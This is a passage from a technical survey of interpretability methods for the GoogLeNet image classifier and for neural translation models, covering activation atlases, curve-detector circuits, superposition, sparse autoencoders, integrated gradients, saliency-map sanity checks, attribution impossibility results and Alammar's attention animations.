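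The team chose which features to turn into patches, and warned that some comparisons revealed no useful patches and some pictures had no effect when pasted in. So the 40% is not the success rate for a randomly chosen picture from the atlas. Still, the atlas led to specific predictions that could have failed, which few other displays of GoogLeNet had done.

### What averaging and projection lose

The average in a grid cell may not resemble any of the activation vectors in that cell. If half the vectors are (4, 0) and the other half are (0, 4), their average is (2, 2), and the optimized image will combine two features that never occurred together. A rare feature can also disappear if a cell contains many more common ones. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice of grid size can hide important features, and in some displays they made the grid finer as the user zoomed in.

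The atlas for 4c projects each vector of 512 numbers down to two, and the result depends on the projection method and its settings. A viewer can trace a path in the atlas from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but according to the article, nobody knows how such a path runs through the original space. Similar features also appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers, so the viewer has to match them by eye.

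Clustering the original vectors would avoid drawing a grid on a distorted map. The team tried several clustering methods but found that the images were subjectively worse and harder to interpret, and that zooming in and out was harder. These are reasonable grounds for designing a display, but relying on them gives clear pictures priority over accurate summaries.

The atlas also doesn't show how activations combine. It includes only the mixtures of channels that were common in the sample, out of the enormous number a layer can produce. It contains no weights, so it cannot show how layer 4b produces the features in 4c.

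### Reading the weights between channels

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the weights directly. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, often a single channel, and a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of networks, circuits of features are understandable, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

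A weight in the middle of a network is hard to interpret without knowing what it connects. If one channel is known to respond to wheels and another to cars, a positive weight from the first to the second makes sense. A channel in a 5×5 branch has 25 weights for each input channel, one per relative position, and these form a small picture.

GoogLeNet complicates this by putting a layer of 1×1 filters before the larger ones. The team multiplied the two sets of weights together. For input channel i, output channel j and relative position (dx, dy), the combined weight is

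```
W[j, i, dx, dy] = Σ_b W_5×5[j, b, dx, dy] · W_1×1[b, i]
```

where b runs over the channels of the 1×1 layer. This ignores the step that replaces negative sums with zero between the two layers. If a channel in the 1×1 layer receives +3 and −5, GoogLeNet passes on 0, but the combined weights treat it as passing on −2. The resulting picture is an approximation, and could show a connection as more inhibiting than it is.

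The best-studied example is a family of about ten channels in 3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Their strongest inputs include simpler curve detectors from 3a. When an earlier and a later detector have the same orientation, the positive weights in the 5×5 grid between them form a curve, so a row of short curve segments along it activates the later detector. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve and suppress the later detector.

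### The evidence for curve detectors

A unit that responds to curves might really respond to something that often comes with curves. Many of the photographs that most activate channel 379 in 3b show clocks, for example. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence that these channels detect curves:

1. Optimized images for the channels reliably show curves.
2. Photographs that activate a channel strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately contain less perfect ones.
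3. Computer-drawn curves activate the channels, while straight lines and sharp corners don't do so strongly.
4. When a photograph rotates, one channel's activation falls as the next one's rises.
5. The weights from earlier layers form a plausible method for detecting curves.
6. Later channels use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
7. Weights that the researchers wrote by hand, following their explanation, produce similar detectors.

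In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined channel 379 in more detail. To see what it responds to in ordinary photographs, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves facing another way. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves. However, the channel activates in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many images with weak activations had no curve that Cammarata had noticed.

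To judge whether the weak activations matter, the team multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs. An activation of 100 that occurs 1% of the time then counts as much as one of 10 that occurs 10% of the time. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the channel's output. The team attributes the rest to labelling mistakes and noise, and supports this with optimized images of the inputs that affected the channel, which reveal faint curves in some of the photographs. But these images come from the channels in 3a that feed channel 379, including the early curve detectors. They may contain curved strokes even where the photograph has none, so they don't confirm the team's explanation.

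The computer-drawn curves gave clearer results because the team controlled every property. The best raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. But barely visible changes to a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are more fragile than their name suggests.

The hand-written network is the most demanding of the seven tests, because writing the weights requires a precise explanation. Olah (2020) reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a slide presentation, that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Curve Circuits* that the resulting detectors responded to drawn curves much as GoogLeNet's do, across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the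 proposed method can detect curves, but GoogLeNet's smaller weights, many of which the team could not explain, may still have another function in photographs.

The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve detectors, but the work took months. *Curve Detectors* says that a quick look at optimized images and photographs is usually enough to identify a unit's main function, so other units need not take as long. The Tübingen experiments are a reason for caution about such quick judgements, and a quick label for an ordinary unit has much less support than the label for channel 379.

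In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of GoogLeNet's roughly 10,000 units "quite well". The 10,000 must include more than the channels of the nine modules. The team understood about 80% of the units in the early layers, so the share must have been far lower in the later ones. The estimate relies on the team's own judgement, and understanding a unit's function does not mean understanding all its connections.

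### A car detector and superposition

Module 4c has a channel that responds to cars. Its weights are positive for window detectors at the top of the filter and for wheel detectors at the bottom, so a car with its windows above its wheels activates the channel strongly. This arrangement would be very hard to guess from an optimized image alone.

GoogLeNet's car channel in 4c connects to several channels in the next module that respond mainly to dogs, rather than to another car channel. Olah and colleagues use the term superposition for when a network spreads a feature over several channels that also represent other things. They think this lets a network represent more features than it has channels. It would also explain polysemantic units such as the one in 4e that responds to both cats and cars.

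A small example shows how this can work. Two units can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart:

```
d_1 = (1, 0)
d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
d_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

A later layer recovers a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only feature 1 is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the later layer gets 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, it gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each appears at half its real strength. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, such as cars and dogs. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units, so adding units makes room for many more features.

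The example also shows how a catalogue of units can miss a feature. An optimized image for the first unit would show feature 1, and an image for the second would show feature 2. Feature 3 lowers both activations, so it would appear in neither image. (GoogLeNet's activations can't be negative, so the details there would differ.)

Superposition also makes weights harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) addressed this by removing connections that contribute little to a unit's response to particular images. The remaining connections could separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit, and in one case they divided a circle detector into excitatory and inhibitory parts. This method helps interpret a unit already chosen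 for study, but it doesn't find features that no single unit represents.

### Sparse autoencoders on GoogLeNet

Sparse autoencoders search for such features directly. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used them on five early layers of GoogLeNet. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector x by adding up feature directions d_i, each multiplied by a strength f_i(x) that is never negative:

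```
x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖
```

Training reduces the loss by adjusting the directions, the constant b and the rule for computing the strengths. The first part of the loss is small when the approximation is accurate, the second is small when few features are used, and λ sets the weight of the second part. For 3a and 3b, Gorton allowed eight times as many features as channels. He trained on 5 billion activation vectors and sampled positions with large activations more often, because most positions show backgrounds, where activations are small.

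Earlier work had shown that the curve detectors in 3b leave gaps at some orientations, where no single channel responds strongly. Gorton used these gaps to test a sparse autoencoder, which should find the missing detectors if superposition hides them. It found features that fill several of the gaps, and tests with computer-drawn curves confirmed their orientations. This is stronger evidence than an appealing set of photographs because the gaps were known beforehand.

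Gorton also examined channel 359 in 3b, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into a detector for each orientation and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ, which made the double detector weaker and the single ones stronger. This result supports the suspicion, but it means that the features a user sees depend partly on λ. Another channel in 3b, which responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

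Gorton sampled photographs at ten levels of activation for each feature to avoid choosing only the clearest ones, but describes the results as examples and does not systematically defend the general trend. Gorton also assumed that a feature would stay within one branch, so the main experiments covered only one branch each of 3a and 3b. In a later test on the whole of 3b, some features were up to 80% concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but many seemed to be spread over several branches, so the original autoencoders must have missed some of them.

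*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the work to modules 4a to 4e and trained on all branches together. Its autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing the strengths. They also use the same weights to compute the strengths and to rebuild the activations. Both changes were meant to reduce the number of features that never activate. The autoencoder for 4c has 8,192 features, 16 for each channel.

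Bozoukov reports that the 5×5 branches from 4b onwards specialize in animals. Features in 4b respond to animals facing left or right, while those in 4d and 4e are more specific to particular species. Colour features in 4d tend to be in the 1×1 branch. GoogLeNet's designers did not assign these roles to the branches, so any such specialization must have developed during training.

The measurements are less conclusive than they look. Bozoukov describes a feature in 4c as specialized because about 40% of its norm (the length of its vector) lies in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the module's 512 channels. That is only slightly above the √(64/512), or 35%, expected for a feature spread evenly over all 512 channels. If the 40% refers to squared length, an even spread would give 12.5%, and the specialization is substantial.

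Bozoukov also traced a circuit through three modules. In 4b, separate features respond to animals facing left and right. Both lead to a feature for animal faces in 4c, which leads to features for white fur and dogs' legs in 4d. The method for finding these links is to remove the activation vector most related to a feature, see which vector in the next layer changes most, and find the feature most similar to that vector. This always produces a best match, even a poor one, so a convincing test would also need to show how large the changes were. The paper gives examples rather than a full list of features.

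In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) also trained a sparse autoencoder on a newer vision model, using the last feature stage of a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft. By the standard of *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers would still need to test whether changing Gorton's curve features alters GoogLeNet's classifications as predicted.

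It is also still disputed whether autoencoder features are generally easier to understand than ordinary units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared them using an automatic score and found no systematic advantage for autoencoder features. The score should rise when a polysemantic unit is split into separate features, because photographs of one thing look more alike than photographs of several. However, an average over many features could hide a real improvement in a few, such as the curve detectors.

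## Integrated gradients applied to both networks

Features and circuits describe what GoogLeNet has learned in general, while attribution scores how much each part of an input, such as a photograph, contributed to one answer. It does not require labels for the units between input and output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced an attribution method called integrated gradients and applied it to five networks, including a GoogLeNet classifier and Google's translation system.

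### Averaging the gradient along a path

The saliency maps that Simonyan and colleagues made in 2013 use the gradient of a class score at the photograph itself. This gradient can be zero even for an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of one variable:

```
f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A function built with ReLU can rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stay flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so a gradient map attributes none of the output to x, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

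The outputs of image classifiers flatten in a similar way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots the output of Inception V4, a successor of GoogLeNet, as a blank image gradually changes into a photograph. The output for the correct class rises early and then barely changes.

Integrated gradients therefore use the gradient along the whole way. The user chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The score of input i is its difference from the baseline, multiplied by the average gradient on the straight path between the two:

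```
IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα
```

F is the output to explain, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2, the difference between the input and the baseline, gives a score of 1.

This score equals the change in output from f(0) to f(2), as it must. Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the two outputs:

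```
Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)
```

If GoogLeNet gives "fireboat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and nearly 0 for a black image, the scores of all the pixels add up to about 0.9.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points. In the example, five points give a score of 0.8 and 100 points give 0.98. By completeness, the scores should sum to the change in output, so a user can compare the two and add points if they differ too much. Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 points enough to get within 5%. The translation system needed 100 to 1,000, which they attribute to its being highly nonlinear.

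Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, if the function is min(x_1, x_2), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), x_1 is the smaller number along the straight path, so integrated gradients give x_1 a score of 1 and x_2 a score of 0. Another method that satisfies completeness changes one input at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

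They used axioms to choose their method because the experimental tests they could think of didn't separate a flaw in the attribution from a flaw in the network. One axiom, sensitivity, rules out the plain gradient for the reason the example shows. Another requires identical scores for two networks that always give identical outputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers by special rules, violates this axiom. The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. They prove four new versions that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods. But these proofs are persuasive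 only to someone who accepts that the axioms describe what an explanation should do.

### Pixels in one figure, words in the other

For GoogLeNet, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline and explained the output for the highest-scoring class. Their figure shows several photographs, each with its predicted class and probability, a picture of the integrated gradients, and one of the plain gradient multiplied by the photograph. To draw the integrated gradients, they combined the values for the three colour channels at each pixel and scaled the photograph's pixels by the result.

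The team judged that integrated gradients brought out the distinctive features of each photograph better than the plain gradient did. In a photograph of a fireboat, the plain gradient highlighted irrelevant features. In one of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf, which the team took as an example of context contributing to a prediction.

This comparison relies on looking at examples, and the way the attributions are drawn helps them look sensible. With a black baseline, each pixel's score already includes its brightness as a factor, and scaling the photograph by these scores multiplies by the brightness again. Some of the boat's outline would therefore show even if the gradients were random.

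The translation figure covers one sentence, "good morning ladies and gentlemen", and its German translation, "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren". The system splits text into word pieces, which are whole words or parts of words. Sundararajan and colleagues attributed the probability of each German piece to the English pieces. Their baseline set the vectors of all the English pieces to zero, except for the start and end markers. The formula gives a score for every entry in a piece's vector. Adding these up gives one score per piece and preserves completeness. Most of the score for "und" went to "and", and most of the score for "Morgen" to "morning".

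The pixel map has 50,176 scores, which mean little individually. A viewer sees them as shapes, and recognizes the shapes largely because they follow the photograph. In the translation figure, a reader can interpret a single score, and anyone who knows both languages would notice if "und" were attributed mainly to "gentlemen". The table is also small, with five English and five German words making 25 pairs. However, a sensible pairing shows only that the scores are plausible. A network could translate "und" correctly for a reason that has little to do with "and" in that sentence.

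The translation figure can also leave out part of the explanation, because the decoder's probability for "Herren" depends on the German words it has already written as well as on the English sentence. Suppose that after "Damen und" it gave "Herren" a probability of 0.6 with a blank source sentence and 0.95 with the real one. The scores of the English words would then add up to only 0.35. The preceding German words would account for most of the prediction, but the figure doesn't show their contribution. GoogLeNet doesn't have this problem because the photograph is its only input.

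The translation system also uses attention, whose weights link source words to target words. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that these weights miss some of a source word's influence, because it can also affect the output through the recurrent states. Integrated gradients cover every route from the source to the output, but require hundreds of backward passes for each piece of the translation.

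### What counts as missing

Every score depends on the baseline. In the one-variable example, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the score at x = 2 from 1 to 0, because the function is flat between 1 and 2. The sign can change too. If a classifier multiplied a pixel's brightness by 2, a dark pixel with a brightness of 0.1 would score 2 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.2 against a black baseline and 2 × (0.1 − 1) = −1.8 against a white one. Both scores are correct, since each measures the change in output from its own baseline.

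Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline for which the output is close to zero and which carries no signal. The second condition matters because a slight alteration to a photograph of a microscope can reduce a network's score for "elephant" to zero. If this photograph were the baseline, traces of it would appear in the map for an elephant. They considered both black images and random noise suitable, but thought black might produce cleaner pictures of edges.

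A text whose word vectors are all zero isn't a valid input to a translation model. Sundararajan and colleagues justified using the zero vector by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents a word of no importance.

A black baseline gives a black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network does with it. Sturmfels and colleagues show this for a killer whale, whose black parts stay dark in the map. Any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. They compared several alternatives on Inception V4:

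| Baseline | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| For each pixel, the possible value furthest from its own | Contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| A blurred copy of the photograph | Favours fine detail over areas that resemble their surroundings |
| Random noise | Hides pixels that happen to match the noise |
| Many training photographs, with the scores averaged | Needs more computation to settle |

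To test the alternative baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified photographs, deleted the highest-scoring pixels, and measured how far the class score fell. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the team deleted pixels by blurring them, so the way pixels are deleted can affect which baseline does best. In a second test, they deleted a box around the centre of each map's scores. All the baselines did only slightly better than random maps, possibly because the main object is usually near the middle of a photograph.

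Sturmfels and colleagues didn't name a best baseline. They also noted that a network has never been trained on photographs with deleted pixels, so its score may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because useful information is missing. The same objection applies to the half-dark images along the path of integrated gradients.

### Maps of networks with random weights

One way to test an attribution method without knowing the correct map is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with Inception v3 and with small networks that classify handwritten digits or clothes. They started at the output and randomized one block after another (Inception v3 has 17) until no learned weights remained, comparing the new maps with the originals after each step. They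 also ran a version that randomized a single layer at a time and left the others as trained.

In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to their labels should differ from the map for a network trained on the true labels.

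Plain gradients changed in both experiments, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the channels of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed as the weights were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. A user could not rely on them to find a fault in the network's weights.

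In the integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks, but the signs of the scores changed. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels identically and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation fell to zero almost at once when they kept the signs, but stayed high when they used absolute values.

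An earlier version of this work, the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three developers of integrated gradients, disputed the paper in a note named after it. They examined integrated gradients on handwritten digits and attributed the similarity to two choices in the paper's analysis.

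One cause of the rank correlation was the use of absolute values, which treats evidence for a class and evidence against it as the same. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to 0. Black pixels also raised the correlation. They make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image, and with a black baseline they score zero for every network, trained or not. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers reach a correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same positions.

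When they left out the black pixels but still used absolute values, the correlation fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. They traced the remaining correlation to the integrated gradients formula, which multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated random lists gave two products with a correlation of 0.424.

The reply is convincing about the numbers, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which appeared later, reports results with and without signs. But the reply doesn't justify the usual way of drawing the maps. Few photographs are 80% black, so shared zeros can't explain why the junco stayed visible. The more likely reason is the brightness factor, which gives bright areas large positive or negative scores whatever the gradients are. A map drawn from absolute values shows those areas but not the signs. Sundararajan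 and Taly agreed that attribution needs more careful visualization and recommended separate channels for positive and negative scores. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues had drawn positive scores in green and negative ones in red for a network that grades eye disease. For GoogLeNet, they scaled the photograph's pixels, a method with no obvious way to show a negative score.

The randomization test also has limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results depend on the images. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the correct object and passed. Sturmfels and colleagues built a set of digit images in which scattered noise encoded the class. An accurate network and a random one had similar maps on these images, even though the accurate network's map was right. A failed test is therefore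 a strong warning, but it doesn't prove that a method is useless for every task.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomization, and concludes that the model relies on the highlighted regions. The test does not support that conclusion, because a method that scrambled the weights and printed them as a picture would also produce a different map for every network without explaining anything.

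### Scores and nearby changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a high integrated gradients score on an input doesn't, in general, show that changing the input would change the output. A user who sees a high score on a watermark in an X-ray will probably still infer that changing the watermark would change the diagnosis. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP, a popular method that averages over combinations of inputs. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

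The one-variable example shows the difficulty. All three functions below have the value 0 at the baseline x = 0 and the value 1 at x = 2, so completeness forces a score of 1 in each case:

| Function | Score at x = 2 | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | None |
| x / 2 | 1 | Output rises |
| x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | 1 | Output falls |

Someone who knows only the score can't tell which function produced it. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any two kinds of behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks, includes one model of each kind with the same score. In the worst case, then, no rule that uses only the score can tell the two kinds apart better than a coin flip. The plain gradient does describe the model's behaviour for very small changes to the input, even though it fails the sensitivity axiom.

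This limits one use of the scores, but a score of 1 still correctly describes the change between the baseline and the input. Trained networks might also behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

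The image experiments treated every pixel as a separate input and sampled ten pixels per image. The largest photographs tested came from CIFAR-10 and are much smaller than GoogLeNet's input. Changing one pixel usually has little effect, and people look at regions, so these results may understate how useful a map is for larger areas. But the theorem also applies to groups of inputs, so showing regions instead of pixels doesn't remove the worst case.

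Bilodeau and colleagues suggest choosing the exact question first, then answering it by running the model many times. In one of their examples, ten pixels contain a watermark, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in them can move the output by more than 1%. For models whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs per model would detect more than 90% of the sensitive ones with no false alarms.

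*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels do, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different inputs. If one network relies on the left pixel of a nearly identical pair and an equally accurate network relies on the right, a ranking faithful to each network has to change when one replaces the other. The paper covers tree-based models and a form of linear regression, not image classifiers. But its result gives a reason to expect that two copies of GoogLeNet trained from different random weights could have different maps without either map being wrong.

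### Replacing patches of the photograph

A year before integrated gradients, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, had explained GoogLeNet's answers by running it repeatedly on altered photographs. Zeiler and Fergus had covered parts of a photograph with a grey square. Zintgraf and colleagues replaced each patch with plausible content instead:

1. Take a patch of 10×10 pixels and the 14×14 pixels around it.
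2. Draw 20 replacements for the patch from a statistical model that predicts it from its surroundings.
3. Run the classifier on each altered photograph and average the probability of the class.
4. Compare this average with the original probability.
5. Repeat for every position of the patch, and give each pixel the average score of the patches that contain it.

The comparison uses odds, the probability of the class divided by the probability of everything else:

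```
score = log₂ odds(class, original) − log₂ odds(class, patch replaced)
```

If replacing a patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5 and the patch scores about 2.6. A negative score means the classifier became more certain without the original patch.

In a photograph of a tabby cat that GoogLeNet classified correctly, the ear was strong evidence for "tabby cat", while large parts of the face were evidence against it. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that GoogLeNet associated the face more with another type of cat. Their display shows evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue, whereas a map of absolute values would show both the ear and the face as important without distinguishing them.

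These scores measure what happens when a particular patch is unknown, which is more concrete than what integrated gradients measure. They don't need a baseline colour, but they depend on the model that fills in the patch. If the surroundings make a patch easy to predict, the replacement resembles the original and the score is low, so a patch in the middle of an elephant's flank may score close to zero even if the flank as a whole matters.

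The visualization also depends on the size of the patch. On AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, single-pixel patches highlighted the outlines of objects, but Zintgraf and colleagues found their signs hard to interpret. The method is slow. In a 224×224 image, a 10×10 patch has 46,225 positions, and trying 20 replacements at each takes more than 900,000 runs of the network. One photograph took about an hour on GoogLeNet on the hardware of the time, whereas integrated gradients need at most a few hundred backward passes.

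## Alammar's animated walk through a translation model

Jay Alammar's blog post *Visualizing A Neural Machine Translation Model* (2018) explains the procedure that all translation models of a certain type follow. The displays in the earlier sections, from class images to attribution maps, show something about a particular trained network. Alammar found that implementing such a translation model required understanding a series of concepts that build on one another, and he thought pictures would make them more accessible. His post uses short animations and no equations, but assumes some knowledge of deep learning.

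### From a box to a row of cells

The first animation shows the whole model as a box that takes in one sequence and outputs another. Alammar then opens the box to show an encoder, a decoder and the vector that passes between them, which he calls the context. He draws the context as a row of four coloured cells, with brighter colours for higher numbers.

Each word also becomes a row of four cells. Further animations show the hidden state changing from word to word, with the encoder and decoder pulsing at each step. The reader learns only afterwards that the context is just the encoder's last hidden state.

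This order makes the bottleneck in the plain design easy to see. Alammar mentions realistic sizes, such as 300 numbers per word and 1,024 for the context. At those sizes, a three-word sentence is 900 numbers, which fit in the context, but the encoder has to compress the 6,000 numbers of a 20-word sentence into the same 1,024.

Another animation shows the "unrolled" view, with a separate copy of the decoder for each step so that all the inputs and outputs are visible at once. Most diagrams in research papers use this view. It can mislead beginners because the row of boxes represents a single network, reused with the same weights at every step.

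Alammar introduces attention last, as two changes to this model. The encoder passes all its hidden states to the decoder, and the decoder does extra computation before producing each word.

### The attention step with numbers

Alammar's example is a three-word French sentence that ends in "étudiant" ("student"). The encoder runs during steps 1 to 3, and the decoder starts at step 4. At step 7, before producing "student", the decoder has to combine the three encoder states into a context vector.

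The post has no numbers for this, so suppose that the scores are 2 for "étudiant", 1 for the second word and 0 for the first. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the softmax gives "étudiant" a weight of 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. With made-up states of four numbers each, the calculation looks like this:

| Source word | Score | Weight | Encoder state | State × weight |
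|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, "étudiant" | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0, 0.5, −0.3) | (0.67, 0, 0.33, −0.20) |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1, 0.5, 0.4) | (0, 0.24, 0.12, 0.10) |
| First | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0, 0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 0.05, 0.09) |
| Sum | | 1 | | (0.67, 0.24, 0.50, −0.01) |

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights as scores of 3, 2 and 1, because a score that is higher by 1 always gets about 2.7 times the weight.

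The multiplication shrinks every state, since no weight can exceed 1, but it shrinks the state for "étudiant" least. Alammar describes this as amplifying the states with high scores and drowning out those with low scores, but the other two words still affect the result. In the fourth cell, they contribute a total of 0.19, which almost cancels the −0.20 from "étudiant". In the third cell, all three states hold the same number, so the sum would be 0.50 whatever the weights were.

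The decoder then joins the context vector to its own hidden state, forming a row of eight cells in the drawings. A small feedforward network (one without recurrence) takes this row as input, and its output indicates the next word. The decoder repeats the process at the next step.

Alammar credits attention to both Bahdanau and colleagues and Luong and colleagues. His drawings follow Luong's paper in using the decoder's current hidden state, so they don't quite match the equations in Bahdanau's 2014 paper. They also show one encoder network instead of the two in Bahdanau's model.

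### What the drawings leave out

Alammar draws the vectors with four cells and tells readers that a real context vector might have 256, 512 or 1,024 numbers. This simplification makes the animations easy to follow, but it means the colours probably don't come from a working model. Real values wouldn't help readers much either, because nothing in the picture connects a bright cell to any property of the sentence.

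He also asks readers to ignore how the decoder computes the scores "for now", and the post doesn't return to the question. The scoring function determines how much each source word counts, and training sets its weights. The animations show what happens to a score of 2 but not why "étudiant" received it, which is a large omission for anyone who wants to know why the model produced a certain word.

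Alammar mentions training only once, to say that the model learned from it how to align words in the two languages. The animations would look the same for an untrained model.

The post also leaves out the search over partial translations. Suppose two candidates for the first word have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If the best second word has a probability of 0.4 after the first candidate and 0.9 after the second, the two-word beginnings have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.36. The search therefore ranks the second beginning higher, even though its first word looked less likely at the first step.

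A reader can follow every step in the post and still not know why a model produced "student" rather than "pupil", because that depends on the trained weights, which the animations don't include. Leaving them out is reasonable in a post about the procedure, but it means the coloured cells don't show what happens inside a working translator.

Other teaching diagrams use invented values too. In his lecture slides *Neural Machine Translation Basics II*, Sennrich drew the decoder translating a German sentence into "of course john has fun". At each step shown, one source word has a weight of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each. These values look chosen for legibility. On the slide with the equations, Sennrich lists his simplifications, including a plainer recurrent unit and a simpler output layer. Such a list takes little space and helps readers see where the drawing differs from models described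 in papers.

Alammar ends with a grid of real attention weights from one of the original papers. According to his caption, the model paid attention correctly when outputting "European Economic Area", whose words come in the reverse order in French. But the caption gives the French as "européenne économique zone", which is the English order. The English phrase was also the model's input, not its output, because the model of Bahdanau and colleagues translated from English to French. These slips don't affect the rest of the explanation, but they show how readily people accept a plausible grid without checking it against the words.

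### Evidence from older algorithm animations

Many people evidently find such posts helpful, though popularity doesn't show how much readers learn. Alammar's post lists translations into eight languages, and his sequel, *The Illustrated Transformer*, lists courses at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other universities that feature it.

Computer scientists faced the same question earlier with algorithm visualization, software that animates the steps of a procedure such as sorting a list. *Algorithm Visualization*, a survey of the field, reports that teachers almost universally view these tools positively and students consistently like them. Some of the studies it covers found that the tools improved understanding, while others found no significant difference. *Rethinking the evaluation of algorithm animations as learning aids* (Kehoe, Stasko and Taylor, 2001) likewise reports that some earlier studies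 had found smaller benefits than hoped.

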